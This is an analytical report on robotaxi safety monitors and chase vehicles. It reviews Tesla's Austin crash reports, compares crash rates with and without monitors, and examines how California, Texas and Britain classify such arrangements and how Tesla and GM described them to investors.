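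In the 2007 race, Oren watched one robot freeze at a stop sign with its chase car parked close behind. Cornell's robot came up behind them, pulled out to pass and froze too, blocking the road. Before MIT's and Cornell's robots collided, MIT's had squeezed past Cornell's chase car because a software bug made the lane appear wider than it was. Fletcher and colleagues wrote that without the bug, MIT's robot would have had to queue behind the chase car. In another incident, a chase driver drove onto the kerb to avoid a paused robot, although there was enough room to pass on the road.

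A chase car may protect the robotaxi from drivers behind it, since a tailgater would hit the chase car first. That is good for the riders, but it may also make the robotaxi's crash record look better than it would without a chase car.

### The record at Cruise and in Beijing

There is very little evidence about chase vehicles at Cruise. In October 2020, its spokesperson could not say whether it would use them. The clearest later evidence is a social media post from 6 January 2023 by Foster, the Austin cyclist, who wrote that Cruise's cars were now driving themselves there with "no people/follow car". This suggests that he had previously seen or heard of follow cars in Austin. Cruise's reply, as Guzman quoted it, addressed the bike lane but not the follow cars.

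In a letter to California's Public Utilities Commission the month before, Cruise (2022) said that it had driven more than 600,000 driverless miles and asked to run a service across San Francisco at all hours, starting with 100 cars. It described the growth of its service by district, time of day and type of rider, and did not list a chase vehicle among those steps. But the letter was about expanding a service that already carried the public, so Cruise had little reason to describe how it had run earlier tests. Cruise may well have used follow cars in Austin before 2023, but their purpose, the size of their crews, whether they had a stop link, and when Cruise started and stopped using them remain unconfirmed.

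It is not yet clear whether Baidu or Pony.ai used chase vehicles in Beijing. Jia and Fan described supervisors who sat inside the cars, but a second car could also have followed. A chase vehicle would make most sense once no employee remained in the cabin, which is when Tesla's appeared. If the companies did use chase vehicles, Beijing's test rules and the companies' Chinese-language announcements are most likely to give their purpose, staffing and dates.

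### What operators would need to disclose

An operator could settle much of this by publishing a few facts, starting with whether the crew could stop the robotaxi at all. If the crew could, the operator should also publish what the robotaxi did when the signal dropped out, how long it took to start braking on command, and how hard it braked.

Measuring only the average delay would not be enough, because a link that usually takes a twentieth of a second may occasionally take two seconds. The company could have crews press the control several hundred times on the streets where the service runs, with nobody aboard and no traffic close behind, and publish the slowest results along with the typical ones. If 300 presses each took effect within a tenth of a second, the company could be 95% confident that fewer than one in a hundred would take longer.

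The number of stops that crews commanded would show how often they thought the software needed help. A count of zero would be ambiguous, because the software might have made no dangerous mistakes or the crew might never have seen one in time. The company would therefore also need to report the crashes and near misses in which the crew did not press the control, and the share of each trip during which the crew had lost sight of the robotaxi. This should take little work for Tesla's first public rides without monitors, since by Musk's account chase cars followed them for only about five days.

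## What the crash reports show

NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* describes a rule that requires companies running automated cars on American roads to report certain crashes to the agency. The rule does not cover Beijing's robotaxis, so the best public record of how cars fared with an observer aboard comes from Tesla. For most of a year, Tesla withheld the written account of every crash as confidential business information, which no other operator of automated cars did. In May 2026 it refiled the reports with the accounts readable, and Electrek's *Tesla finally reveals what happened in 17 'Robotaxi' crashes* reprinted them all. The crashes happened between July 2025 and March 2026, all in Austin and all to Model Ys with a monitor aboard. In nine of the 17, the Tesla was moving at 2 mph or less.

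The accounts contradict some earlier readings of the crashes. In February 2026, when little more than the speed and the type of object was public, Gioino (2026), in *By Tesla's own math, it reveals that its robotaxis are 4x worse*, called a 17 mph collision with a fixed object perhaps the most damning of the recent crashes. According to the later account, uneven pavement had punctured a tyre, and the car touched a kerb while pulling over. In March, Electrek (2026) reported a 15th crash, into a fixed object at 9 mph with the automated system engaged. The later account of that crash shows that a teleoperator was driving.

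The reports have also changed after filing. Tesla first recorded only property damage in one July 2025 crash and later added that someone had gone to hospital. It removed its mention of airbags and towing from two other reports. NHTSA warns in the data notes to its *Standing General Order 2021-01 Incident Report* that entries may be incomplete or unverified. For the crashes below, though, the two published sets of narratives differ on little except the month of the puncture.

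### Which crashes a stop control could have prevented

In seven of the 17 crashes, another vehicle hit the Tesla while it was stopped or creeping forward. SUVs, a passenger car and a pickup truck ran into the back of it at junctions, a pedicab clipped its mirror, a motor scooter bumped it from behind, and a turning city bus scraped its side with a bicycle rack. A stop button would not have helped in the cases where the Tesla had already stopped.

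The one doubtful case among the seven is a July 2025 crash in a right-turn lane. The Tesla stopped to yield, then crept forward at up to 2 mph while still yielding, and an SUV ran into it. Stopping again would not have helped. A safety driver might have judged the gap in traffic and gone, or kept the car still until the road was clear. Either would have been easier for the driver behind to predict.

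The other ten look like this.

| Date | Speed | What happened | What a stop control could have done |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | 8 mph | A teleoperator drove the car into a metal fence | Prevented it, if the control works during remote driving |
| September 2025 | 6 mph | The car turned into a parking lot and hit a metal chain | Prevented it, if the monitor saw the chain |
| October 2025 | 18 mph | The side mirror hit a trailer hitch that stuck out into the street | Prevented it only with an early decision |
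| January 2026 | 4 mph | The left mirror touched a parked tow truck | Prevented it, if the monitor could judge the gap |
| January 2026 | 1 mph | The car reversed into a wooden pole | Prevented it, if the monitor was looking back |
| January 2026 | 2 mph | A rear tyre touched a kerb as the car reversed into a parking space | Prevented it, if the monitor could see the kerb |
| January 2026 | 9 mph | A teleoperator drove the car into a construction barricade | Prevented it, if the control works during remote driving |
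| September 2025 | 27 mph | A dog ran into the road; the car slowed and swerved but touched it | Very little |
| September 2025 | 6 mph | Another car reversed into the Tesla's side in a parking lot | Perhaps softened it |
| December 2025 or January 2026 | 17 mph | The car touched a kerb while pulling over with a punctured tyre | Avoided the kerb by leaving the car in the lane |

In the first seven rows, the Tesla drove into something stationary, which is the kind of crash a stop control exists to prevent. Two of the last three crashes involved a moving dog and a reversing car, and the software had already slowed and steered. In the other, the Tesla scraped a kerb after a puncture while the software was moving the damaged car out of traffic, as a Level 4 system should.

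Alvarez (2026), in *Tesla's Robotaxi crashes in Austin from July 2025 to March 2026*, attributed eight of the same crashes to third parties, seven to the software and two to teleoperators. His count differs because he attributed the reversing car crash to a third party, and the dog and the puncture to the software. By either count, a monitor with a button had no real chance of preventing about half of the crashes.

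The software was driving in five of the seven crashes that a monitor might have prevented, and in four of those five the car was moving at 6 mph or less. Even a monitor who took 1.5 seconds to act could stop a car from 6 mph in under five metres. The difficulty was seeing the object, or realising that the car had not detected it. A thin chain is hard to spot, and a monitor facing forward cannot watch the corner of a kerb beside the right rear wheel.

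The choice of seat may have mattered more in these two contacts than in the emergencies people usually imagine. The tow truck touched the left mirror, and the barricade scraped the front-left corner. A safety driver sits next to that mirror, while an observer in the passenger seat has to judge the gap from the far side of the car. Two contacts are too few to prove that the seat mattered, but the explanation is plausible.

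Tesla recorded two injuries in the 17 crashes. After the crash in the right-turn lane, the monitor reported pain and sought a medical evaluation. The car in the fence crash had no passengers, so the person hurt there was probably the monitor too. An observer is one more person in the car who can be hurt, so comparing injury rates would put the monitored stage at a disadvantage, however well the monitors did their job.

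### Two crashes with a teleoperator driving

In July 2025 a robotaxi stopped on the right side of a street and did not move forward, so the monitor asked for support. A teleoperator took control, turned left across the street, mounted the kerb and hit a fence. In January 2026 another monitor asked for help with navigation, and a teleoperator took over the stopped car and drove it straight into a temporary barricade at a construction site.

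Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis* reported that the monitors were behind the wheel in both crashes. Tesla reported only that they were in the vehicle. It had previously said that monitors sat in the driver's seat only on trips that used a highway, so they were more likely in the passenger seat.

If so, these two crashes are the clearest evidence in the file against putting the monitor in the passenger seat. The monitor could see the fence directly but had no steering wheel or pedals, while the teleoperator had full control but saw the street through delayed camera video. A safety driver would have had both the view and the controls, and would have driven around whatever the software couldn't handle without anyone needing to call a teleoperator.

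It is unclear why the monitors did not stop the cars. At 9 mph, a person who takes 1.5 seconds to react needs about seven metres to stop, and the teleoperators may not have left that much room. Tesla has not said publicly whether the monitor's button still works while a teleoperator is driving. A monitor who had just asked a teleoperator for help also had reason to assume that the teleoperator had seen the barricade.

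Remote-driving crashes continued after Tesla began removing its monitors. Electrek's *Tesla remote operator crashed a ‘Robotaxi’ in Houston, NHTSA data shows* described a May 2026 crash in which a remote operator hit a hidden tree stump at 2 mph while trying to get a car out of a dead-end road. *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans*, from Motorhead (2026), a newsletter critical of Tesla, counted five remote-driving crashes up to September 2026, three of them after the removals began. In four of the five, the car had stopped or could not proceed by itself before the operator took over. Motorhead found no crashes that happened while a person was driving remotely among more than 2,700 reports from Waymo and Zoox.

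Crash reports exist only for collisions, so every remote intervention they describe ended in one, as Electrek observed. Tesla does not disclose how often its teleoperators take over, so they may have freed stuck cars thousands of times without a collision.

### What never reaches the file

The crash data also omit crashes that monitors prevent, which is their main flaw. If the software would crash *c* times per mile with nobody stepping in, and monitors prevent a share *p* of those crashes, the reported rate is *c* × (1 − *p*). Fifteen reports could therefore come from software that would have crashed 15 times with monitors who prevented nothing, or 60 times with monitors who prevented three-quarters of the crashes. Tesla does not publish how often its monitors intervene, so outsiders cannot tell the two cases apart.

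Riders' videos and posts from 2025 show a few incidents missing from the 17 reports, such as the monitors' stops for the reversing UPS truck and at the railway crossing. The reports also leave out the rides on which a monitor had to change seats and drive the car away. The drive in the oncoming lane and the sudden braking on the first day are missing too, because they ended without a collision.

The filmed cases are too few to give a rate, but they show that the software can make more serious mistakes than the crash reports suggest. The federal reports mostly describe minor damage such as scraped mirrors, and the worst outcome in them is a monitor left sore by a bump at 2 mph. The worst failure that a monitor is known to have caught would have put a car with a passenger in front of a train.

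Crash reports omit dangerous driving that doesn't cause a crash, whether or not a monitor is aboard. TecnoAndroid's *Robotaxi Tesla* reported in October 2026 that NHTSA was examining claims that robotaxis had exceeded the speed limit near schools, without any collisions or injuries. An observer with a stop control would have been little use in these cases, since the remedy for speeding is to slow down.

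Electrek drew a stronger conclusion in January 2026. It estimated that Tesla's robotaxis were crashing nine times as often as human drivers, and found this especially damning because every robotaxi mile had a monitor aboard who could step in. That reasoning is sound as far as it goes, since any effect the monitors had would have been to hide some of the software's errors. The ninefold estimate is much less reliable, because its human baseline counts crashes reported to the police, and few people would report a pedicab brushing their mirror. When Electrek added an estimate of unreported crashes, the human rate rose from about one crash every 500,000 miles to one every 200,000.

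### Crash rates with and without monitors

By the usual figures, Tesla's reported crash rate did not rise when the monitors left. Other things being equal, it should have risen if they had been preventing many crashes. Tesla reported 14 crashes in an estimated 800,000 miles to mid-January 2026, all with monitors, or one every 57,000 miles. From May to September 2026 it reported 24 crashes with no monitor aboard. Motorhead put the driverless distance up to then at nearly 2 million miles, which gives one crash every 83,000 miles.

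The crash rate for driverless cars is about 0.7 times the rate for monitored cars, but the counts are too small to establish a difference in either direction. The standard error of the logarithm of the ratio is roughly √(1/14 + 1/24), or 0.34, which gives a 95% interval from 0.36 to 1.3. Driverless cars might have crashed about a third as often as monitored cars or about 30% more often.

The mileage behind the driverless rate is fairly well supported. Tesla reported 380,000 miles in late July. James (2026) reported in *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million* that the total had passed a million by 3 September, and Tesla's safety report gives 3.1 million by 18 October. If the total grew by a steady percentage each day between those two dates, it reached about 2 million at the end of September. All three reported totals come from Tesla, but they are at least consistent with one another.

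The same interpolation casts doubt on Motorhead's claim that robotaxi crashes have grown faster than miles. The driverless fleet had nine crashes over roughly 460,000 miles by the end of July, then nine more over about the same distance in August. In September it had six over about a million miles. Unless late filings add to September's total, the rate stayed level and then fell.

The 800,000-mile figure behind the monitored rate is much less certain. According to reasoning quoted in DSHR's Blog (2026), it was extrapolated to mid-January from the roughly 700,000 paid miles through November shown in Tesla's earnings material. But Tesla North's *Tesla Q4 Earnings* (2026), reporting on the same earnings release in late January, said only that paid miles had "exceeded 600,000". Jacobs, in *Tesla Robotaxis are crashing more often than human drivers, data shows*, used roughly 500,000 miles for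 the period to November.

Austin's own mileage may have been lower still. On its October 2025 earnings call, Tesla reported a quarter of a million miles in Austin and more than a million in the Bay Area, where an employee sits at the wheel (Webull, *Tesla (TSLA) Q3 2025 Earnings Call Transcript*, 2025). At the pace of its first four months, the Austin fleet would have reached about 420,000 miles by mid-January. To reach 800,000 by then, it would have had to drive more than three times as far each day after the call as it had before. The fleet was growing, though Bloomberg Law's *Tesla’s Austin Robotaxis Report 14 Crashes in First Eight Months* (2026) described the growth as slow.

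Paid miles could also understate the distance driven. At least seven of the 14 monitored crashes happened with no passenger aboard, some presumably on the way to a customer. If Tesla's paid total leaves out such trips, the crash count includes trips whose miles are missing. The next table shows how much the comparison depends on the monitored mileage used, with the driverless figures held at 24 crashes in 2 million miles. Its last row assumes one unpaid mile for every two paid ones.

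| Miles with monitors to mid-January 2026 | Miles per crash | Driverless rate ÷ monitored rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 420,000 (Austin at its early pace) | 30,000 | 0.36 | 0.19 to 0.70 |
| 600,000 (Tesla's stated minimum of paid miles) | 43,000 | 0.51 | 0.27 to 0.99 |
| 800,000 (the usual estimate) | 57,000 | 0.69 | 0.36 to 1.3 |
| 1,200,000 (adding unpaid trips) | 86,000 | 1.0 | 0.53 to 2.0 |

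No row indicates that reported crashes became more common after the monitors were gone. The first two rows even suggest that driverless cars crashed less often, but much else changed at the same time, so this doesn't show that monitors cause crashes.

The most important change is the software, as the driverless miles came months later, on newer versions. Tesla also chose when and where to remove the monitors, and presumably began where its cars were already doing best. If the software became four times as reliable between the two periods, monitors could have prevented nearly two-thirds of the crashes that would have happened without them, and the ratio would still be 0.7. If the software and the streets had stayed the same, the top of the interval would mean that monitors prevented at most about a quarter of those crashes.

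Monitored and driverless trips also covered a different mix of streets. All 14 monitored crashes happened in Austin, while about a third of the driverless miles to mid-October were in other cities. When Electrek wrote about the Houston crash, Tesla had three active cars there and seven in Dallas, in very small service areas. Monitored trips could include highways, where there are usually fewer crashes per mile, and driverless trips apparently did not. None of the crashes in the 43 reports was on a highway, according to AutoGuide's *NHTSA Reports 8 Tesla Cybercab Crashes, Including One At High Speed*.

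Monitored cars also ran until midnight from the first day of the Austin service, while according to TecnoAndroid, Tesla had only just extended its driverless hours there to midnight in October 2026. Tesla says that 862,000 of its driverless miles were at night and 113,000 in rain. Without the same breakdown for the monitored miles, nobody outside the company can adjust for night driving or rain.

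Monitors may also have led Tesla to report more crashes. An employee in the car can feel a tyre brush a kerb at 2 mph, which an empty car could detect only with its sensors. NHTSA says companies learn of crashes mostly from data the vehicles transmit, and that reports from the field are the second-largest source for automated driving systems. It adds that its counts are not adjusted for miles driven and cannot be used to compare manufacturers. The same limit applies to comparing one manufacturer's counts from two periods.

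One pair of crashes is almost a controlled comparison. In September 2025, a robotaxi with a monitor turned into a parking lot in Austin and hit a metal chain at 6 mph. In May 2026 one without a monitor, by Motorhead's dating, turned into a parking lot in Dallas and hit a thin metal chain at 5 mph. The result was much the same with or without a monitor, and the cars were still failing to avoid chains after eight months of software updates.

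That crash also contradicts what Tesla told investors in July 2026. According to Fox Business' *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with 'zero notable incidents'*, Ashok Elluswamy said any reported incidents on the driverless miles had involved "other actors impacting us when we were stationary". This was true of the two June crashes in Austin and Dallas that EVwire described, but not of the incidents involving the chain and the tree stump in Houston.

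The public record does not allow the comparison that critics of the passenger seat would prefer, between monitors and safety drivers. Tesla's *Q2 2026 Update* confirms that its Bay Area service runs on the supervised version of its software. NHTSA puts crashes of such cars in a separate file for driver assistance, where Tesla still redacts its accounts of them. The redacted accounts include those of four September 2026 crashes of Cybercab test cars with a human at the wheel, one at 53 mph in Philadelphia.

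### Tesla's safety report and the hospital case

In October 2026 Tesla published a Robotaxi Safety Report covering its driverless miles from 22 January to 18 October. According to Tesla Mag's summary, the cars drove 3.1 million miles, injured nobody, set off no airbags and hit no pedestrian or cyclist. Tesla estimated that human drivers would have caused 9.1 collisions with injuries, 4.1 that set off airbags and 0.52 with a pedestrian or cyclist over the same distance.

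The federal file, however, contains a driverless crash from late summer 2026 that put someone in hospital. Tesla's figure for people injured differs because it includes only collisions in which the robotaxi made the first contact, whether software or a remote operator was driving. Tesla gives an example of a crash this excludes, in which another vehicle hit an SUV and pushed it into a robotaxi waiting at a stop sign, and a person in one of the other vehicles went to hospital. This is almost certainly the crash in the federal file, where Tesla has to report crashes regardless of who caused them.

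Excluding that crash is reasonable because a parked van would have fared no better. Including it would not change much. If 9.1 is the correct expected number of injury collisions for human drivers, the chance of their having one or none is about 1 in 900.

The first-contact rule has the same weakness in other cases. If a robotaxi brakes hard for no reason, as one did on the first day in Austin, and the car behind hits it, Tesla's count excludes anyone hurt, because the other car made first contact. The rule would also have excluded the monitor's injury in the right-turn lane, where the Tesla's hesitation may have contributed.

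Tesla's other zero counts vary in strength as evidence. When 4.1 airbag collisions are expected, there would be none by luck about once in 60 tries, so that zero is fairly impressive if Tesla's benchmark suits the slow streets its cars use. When only 0.52 collisions with pedestrians or cyclists are expected, there would be none about 59% of the time, so that zero is almost no evidence about the safety of the people a monitor is mainly there to protect.

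AutoGuide pointed out that the report leaves out miles driven with monitors, so Tesla has published no comparison of its own between the two stages.

### What would settle the question

Tesla could run a randomized trial of monitors, keeping the software, streets and hours the same in both groups. If driverless cars crashed 12 times per million miles and monitors prevented a third of reported crashes, each group would have to drive about 10 million miles for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Tesla's driverless fleet was covering roughly half a million miles a week in late October 2026, so the trial would take about nine months, with an employee in half the cars.

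Engineers would get an answer sooner from a log of interventions, which would include the near misses that the crash reports leave out. For each time a monitor stopped the car, they would replay the recording in simulation without the monitor's command and let the software keep driving. The stop would count as a prevented crash if the simulated car hit something, and the impact speed would show how serious the crash would have been.

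Suppose the log for the first seven months held 40 stops, 12 of which ended in a collision with a stationary object when simulated. The software also drove into a stationary object in five real crashes, so the monitors would have caught 12 out of 17 such collisions, or about 70%. If none of the 40 ended in a simulated collision, the monitors would mostly have been stopping the car unnecessarily. The log would also have to include stops that made matters worse, such as one after which another driver rear-ended the car.

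Simulation is much more reliable for a chain, a pole or a train than for a cyclist or an oncoming driver who might have reacted. Tesla would also be judging its own cars, so an outside laboratory should rerun a sample of the cases, including some in which Tesla's engineers concluded that the car would have been fine.

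## What the arrangement counts as in law and in company statements

Tesla's crash figures separate miles with a monitor aboard from miles without one, but regulators use a different distinction. California classifies cars by whether anyone inside is in a position to drive, so a car with an observer in the passenger seat falls into the same category as an empty one. Texas has paid even less attention to the observer. A company that calls such a car driverless may therefore be using the word as a regulator would, even if most people who hear it picture a car with no staff inside.

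### California's two testing permits

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) finished rewriting its testing rules in 2026. The new rules took effect on 28 April (TÜV Rheinland, *USA*, 2026). The Teamsters union sued in August to have them repealed (Popa, *California's first self-driving trucks are already testing*, 2026). A company tests with a safety driver, then without one, and only then applies to run a commercial service (Mishra, 2026). Ordinary cars must cover 50,000 miles in each testing phase.

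California DMV's *Order to Adopt*, the text of the new rules, defines a test driver as a person in the driver's seat who watches the road and the system and can take over immediately. A company needs a "drivered" permit to test with such a person and a driverless permit to test without one, regardless of who else is in the car. Cruise held a driverless permit when it put observers in its San Francisco cars in 2020.

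The DMV defines the driver's seat as any sitting or standing position inside the car from which a person can perform the driving task. A front passenger seat with its own steering wheel and pedals might qualify. A seat with only a driving instructor's brake pedal would not, because the driving task includes steering, and a stop button gives even less control.

To get a driverless permit in California, a company must first cover 50,000 miles with a test driver. It must also certify that the car is Level 4 or 5, keep a communication link with remote staff, and answer calls from the emergency services within 30 seconds. It needs at least 25,000 miles with a test driver before it can extend the permit to new areas, new hours or a top speed more than 15 mph higher. An observer in the passenger seat reduces none of these requirements, so a company cannot use one as a shortcut to the label "driverless".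 This weakens the claim that the arrangement is just for show in California.

The testing rules do not exclude miles driven with an observer in the car from the driverless phase. A company could apparently complete that phase with an employee in every car, then apply to carry paying customers without ever having tested an empty one. DMV officials review each company's safety case and can ask for more information, so they could object, but they could not tell from the mileage total that observers had been aboard.

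### Who counts as the driver

While the automated system is engaged, nobody in a California car with an observer is legally its driver. The DMV uses "driver" for a person in physical control when the system is off. Since July 2026, a police officer who sees the car break a traffic rule can issue a notice of noncompliance to the manufacturer. The observer is not responsible for the car's driving under this procedure.

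The observer is not a passenger either, since the DMV's definition excludes anyone who monitors the vehicle. The closest term in the rules is "support personnel". After an incident, officials can impose several restrictions on a company, including requiring a test driver or support personnel in the vehicle under certain conditions. The DMV does not define the term, but its use in this restriction suggests that officials think an employee who cannot drive may still reduce the risk.

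The definitions of remote driver and remote assistant could also cover the observer if officials read them literally. California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* (2026) explains that the department aligned both with SAE International's standard, under which a remote driver can be inside the car. An observer who pressed Tesla's "Stop in Lane" button might therefore be a remote driver, because braking is part of driving. One who pressed "Pull Over" might be a remote assistant, because the DMV's definition includes alerting the system that it needs to reach a minimal risk condition. But the rules also describe remote support as the work of "a remotely located human", which suggests that someone in the car would not qualify.

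The observer's classification affects what the company must do. A remote driver needs a state permit, a clean driving record and training for each task. A remote assistant needs an ordinary licence and training. If the observer is neither, the testing rules set no qualifications for the job, because the driverless permit lifts the requirements on test drivers' records and training, including practice in recovering from hazardous situations. A company may therefore free itself from the state's training standard for an employee by moving them from the left front seat to the right.

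The move also removes the employee's interventions from the state's reports. A company with a drivered permit must report monthly every time a test driver took over because of a system failure. A company with a driverless permit instead reports "immobilizations", in which a car stops in a live lane and somebody has to retrieve it or drive it away. If an observer stops a car before a railway crossing and lets it continue after the train passes, neither report would include the event. If the stop was hard and the road had a limit of at least 35 mph, it might appear as a braking event, but that form records what object the system perceived, not whether a person pressed a button.

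The DMV dropped its requirement to report every takeover, even precautionary ones, because it found that the reports gave little insight into safety. The new reports may well be better for comparing safety drivers, but they include almost nothing about the observer's work.

The testing rules do not mention chase vehicles. A crew that could stop the robotaxi over a radio link would fit the definitions of remote staff better than an observer does, because the crew is outside the robotaxi. The company would then have to train the crew, and its safety case would have to give the average and maximum delay on a remote assistant's link. These details would give outsiders much of what they need to judge a chase car's usefulness, but the company can ask the DMV to keep business information confidential. If the crew had no link, the rules would treat the chase car as ordinary traffic.

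### Why Tesla's Bay Area cars have someone at the wheel

A company that wants to carry passengers in California also needs permission from the state's Public Utilities Commission. The Commission's *Resolution TL-19137* (2022), which approved Cruise's paid night service, describes separate programmes for rides with and without a safety driver. Each type has a pilot programme, in which rides are free, and a deployment programme, in which the company can charge. Inside Global Tech (2026) noted that the DMV's new rules did not change the Commission's requirements. Teslarati's *Tesla, Zoox, Waymo get clear path for robotaxi airport pickups in California* (2026) reported that the Commission opened all four programmes to airport trips in December 2026.

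Tesla's Bay Area service has run outside all four. In July 2025, The Star's *Tesla to roll out human-driven chauffeur service in Bay Area* (2025) reported that Tesla held only the DMV's permit to test with a safety driver. The DMV told reporters that this permit does not cover commercial passenger service, according to San Jose Inside's *Tesla’s Bay Area Employees-only ‘Robotaxi’ Rollout in Bay Area Has Human Driver*. Tesla carries customers under a charter permit, the kind limousine firms use.

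Pat Tsen, the Commission's deputy executive director, said in an interview reported in The News Wheel's *Tesla Is Not Running a Robotaxi Service in California, State Regulator Confirms* that Tesla's software is Level 2 and that the employee at the wheel is the driver, not a safety monitor. Tesla cannot move this employee to the passenger seat for the same reason that a limousine firm cannot move its driver there. It would need a driverless testing permit from the DMV and a place in one of the Commission's driverless programmes.

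The table shows how California would classify the same Model Y in different arrangements.

| Arrangement | Category in California | Can the company charge riders? |
|---|---|---|
| Employee at the wheel, software classed as Level 2 | Ordinary chauffeured car | Yes, with a charter permit |
| Employee at the wheel, software classed as Level 4 | Drivered testing | Not until deployment |
| Observer in the passenger seat with a stop button | Driverless testing | Not until deployment |
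| Nobody aboard, chase vehicle behind | Driverless testing | Not until deployment |
| Nobody aboard, no chase vehicle | Driverless testing | Not until deployment |

The last three arrangements have the same legal status, though they protect the public to very different degrees. The top two put the same person in the same seat and differ in how the company and the state classify the software. By calling it Level 2, Tesla can charge fares at once and does not have to file the trip reports that Waymo and Zoox file with the Commission. In Austin, Tesla describes its robotaxi software as Level 4.

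The DMV's new rules make it harder to rely on the label alone. Officials deciding whether a car is autonomous can now consider the manufacturer's demonstrations, other regulators' reports and press coverage. The rules also count a car as autonomous if it was "designed with the goal" of Level 3 or higher. If officials concluded that Tesla's Bay Area cars met that definition, the employee would still have to stay at the wheel, but Tesla would have to stop charging for rides until it had the right permits.

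Musk has blamed regulators for the delay. In October 2024 he called California's approval process long and said he would be shocked if Tesla were not approved the following year. Newsmax's *Tesla Yet to Advance California Robotaxi Permits* (2026) reported that Tesla logged no autonomous test miles in the state in 2025, for the sixth year in a row, leaving its total since 2016 at 562, and that it had applied for no further permits. Ten cars driving 100 miles a day would cover the required 50,000 miles in 50 days, so the mileage requirement cannot explain the delay. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who has advised the DMV, said that "regulators are ready, and they are not."

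Tesla has questioned the need for minimum mileages and for testing on California roads, and it could reasonably argue that its Texas experience should count. But it chose not to start the process. In December 2026, Teslarati still reported that every Tesla taxi in California had a human driver.

### Texas and Britain

Under a 2017 Texas law, the owner of an engaged automated driving system counts as the car's operator for purposes of traffic law, whether or not the owner is in the car. No licensed human has to be aboard. The law gives no role to a passenger-seat observer or to the crew of a chase vehicle. If the system is off and an employee has moved into the driver's seat, that employee is driving in the ordinary sense.

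When Tesla launched in Austin in June 2025, it could therefore have put an employee in any seat or sent the car out without one. Supporters can point out that Tesla took a precaution the state did not require. Critics can answer that no rule led Tesla to choose the passenger seat over the driver's seat, and that leaving the driver's seat empty did not commit it to any official test, whereas in California it would have.

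Senate Bill 2807, the 2025 law that critics linked to Tesla's freeway seating, now requires companies to get the Texas DMV's authorisation before carrying passengers or goods commercially in cars without a human driver. A company must state, among other things, that the car can reach a minimal risk condition if the automated system fails. The car must be able to do this itself, so an observer's stop button cannot satisfy the requirement.

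Texas also keeps a public register of these vehicles. On 17 November 2026 it listed 1,507 Teslas and 1,321 Waymos, according to Teslarati's *Tesla’s Cybercab fleet just had its biggest day ever* (2026). Teslarati cautioned that registration does not mean a car is carrying riders, and that the register does not show where the cars will operate. The register also does not show whether a car has a monitor on board or a chase car behind it, as any of the 734 Model Ys among the Teslas could. Investors who use it to measure Tesla's progress therefore cannot tell how many cars the company has run without either.

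The British government's code of practice for trials, which is guidance rather than law, calls for a driver or operator, inside or outside the vehicle, who is ready and able to resume control. Beijing's permits specify where the person sits, but the British test depends only on whether the person can control the vehicle. A person at a remote steering wheel could pass, but an observer who can stop the car and not steer it probably could not, since stopping a car is only part of controlling it.

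### Cruise in Houston, October 2024

In its quarterly filing on 22 October 2024, General Motors told investors that "Cruise has resumed limited driverless testing in Houston, Texas." Mathews called the line short and somewhat ambiguous. It omitted the passenger-seat observers, whom a Cruise spokesperson described to her the same day. In the months before, Cruise had tested in Houston, Dallas and Phoenix with safety drivers at the wheel.

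GM's wording was correct by California's categories, because no one in the car could drive it. But the tests were in Texas, which had no driverless testing permit at the time, so investors had no official definition to consult. The word "resumed" made the line more misleading, because Cruise had run its cars with nobody aboard before they came off the road in 2023, and a reader would naturally assume it had gone back to that. "Limited" might have hinted at the observer, but it could equally have meant a few cars or a small area.

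GM used "driverless" in a different sense that day. Its earnings statement said that it expected Cruise to return to "driverless commercial AV operations" at a date not yet decided. There, the word presumably meant that no employee would be in the car, as in Cruise's earlier taxi service. An investor comparing the two documents could have concluded that the Houston testing was already the last step before paid rides, when Cruise still had to remove the observer.

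The distinction mattered to GM's finances. Cruise lost $435 million in the quarter, GM was considering outside investment, and cars with observers still save no wages. GM had reason to be brief, and Mathews reports nothing to suggest that Cruise tried to hide the observers once she asked. Still, adding "with an employee in the front passenger seat" would have made the line clear.

### What counts as a driverless mile

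California's DMV sorts test miles by permit, and a mile with an observer in the passenger seat or a chase car behind counts as driverless. Since late August 2026, 120 days after the rules took effect, companies have had to report each car's autonomous miles every month, with drivered and driverless testing counted separately.

Waymo uses the term "rider-only", which rules out an observer but does not by itself rule out a chase car. However, EVXL's *Tesla’s Austin Robotaxis Crash Every 57,000 Miles* (2026), a trade blog article, says that Waymo has driven more than 200 million miles with no monitor, no chase car and no human backup. "No human backup" is overstated if it includes remote staff, who advise Waymo's cars when they are stuck.

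Tesla uses the term "unsupervised", which its executives applied to the mileage totals they announced in July and September 2026, according to Teslarati's *Tesla crosses major Unsupervised Self-Driving milestone* (2026). October's safety report covers a period beginning on 22 January, during which, according to Tesla Mag, no safety employee was aboard.

Tesla's mileage count starts on the day of the first customer rides without monitors, when chase cars were following some of the robotaxis. The total therefore probably includes miles driven with a staffed car behind, though Tesla has not confirmed this. "No safety employee aboard" would be true of those miles, because the employees were in the chase cars. By Koopman's test, whether "unsupervised" would also be true depends on what the crews were there to do.

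There were probably very few such miles. The estimate of eight cars over the first five days gives about 4,000, which is about 0.13% of the 3.1 million miles in October's report and about 1% of the total Tesla announced in July. If the chase cars stopped when Musk suggested, these miles are too few to affect conclusions drawn from the 3.1 million.

But the share was far higher at the start. On 28 January, when Musk discussed the new service with investors, most of Tesla's unsupervised miles with customers may have been driven with a chase car behind. An investor who took that week's rides as evidence that the software could run alone would have been relying on trips that a Tesla employee may have been ready to stop. The same could have happened unnoticed whenever Tesla opened a new city. Its three Florida cities had about 160,000 miles between them by mid-October, only about 5% of the national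 total. But if chase cars had followed all of those miles, none of the evidence from Florida would show that the software could run alone.

Tesla's "unsupervised" mileage may also include distance driven by teleoperators, in which case a human was at the controls for some of it. That distance is presumably small, since remote driving is mostly used to move stuck cars, but Tesla has not given a figure.

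Riders know more than investors about some of this. A customer in the Bay Area can see the driver, and Newsmax reported that Tesla's disclosures to customers there describe the software as driver assistance. A customer in Austin in January could have seen the chase car through the back window. But riders could not have known whether the crew in the chase car had a stop control, or whether a remote employee was watching the trip.

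Tesla has described the same service differently to different audiences. In February 2026, according to The News Wheel, it acknowledged in comments to California's regulator that its robotaxi service relied on in-car human drivers and remote operators in both Austin and the Bay Area. In the same proceeding, it sought to keep using "driverless" and "self-driving" in its marketing. If The News Wheel's summary is exact, Tesla called its Austin monitors drivers in a regulatory filing a few weeks after it had announced rides without them. Both statements can be true, because most of its Austin cars still had monitors then, but few investors would have read the filing.

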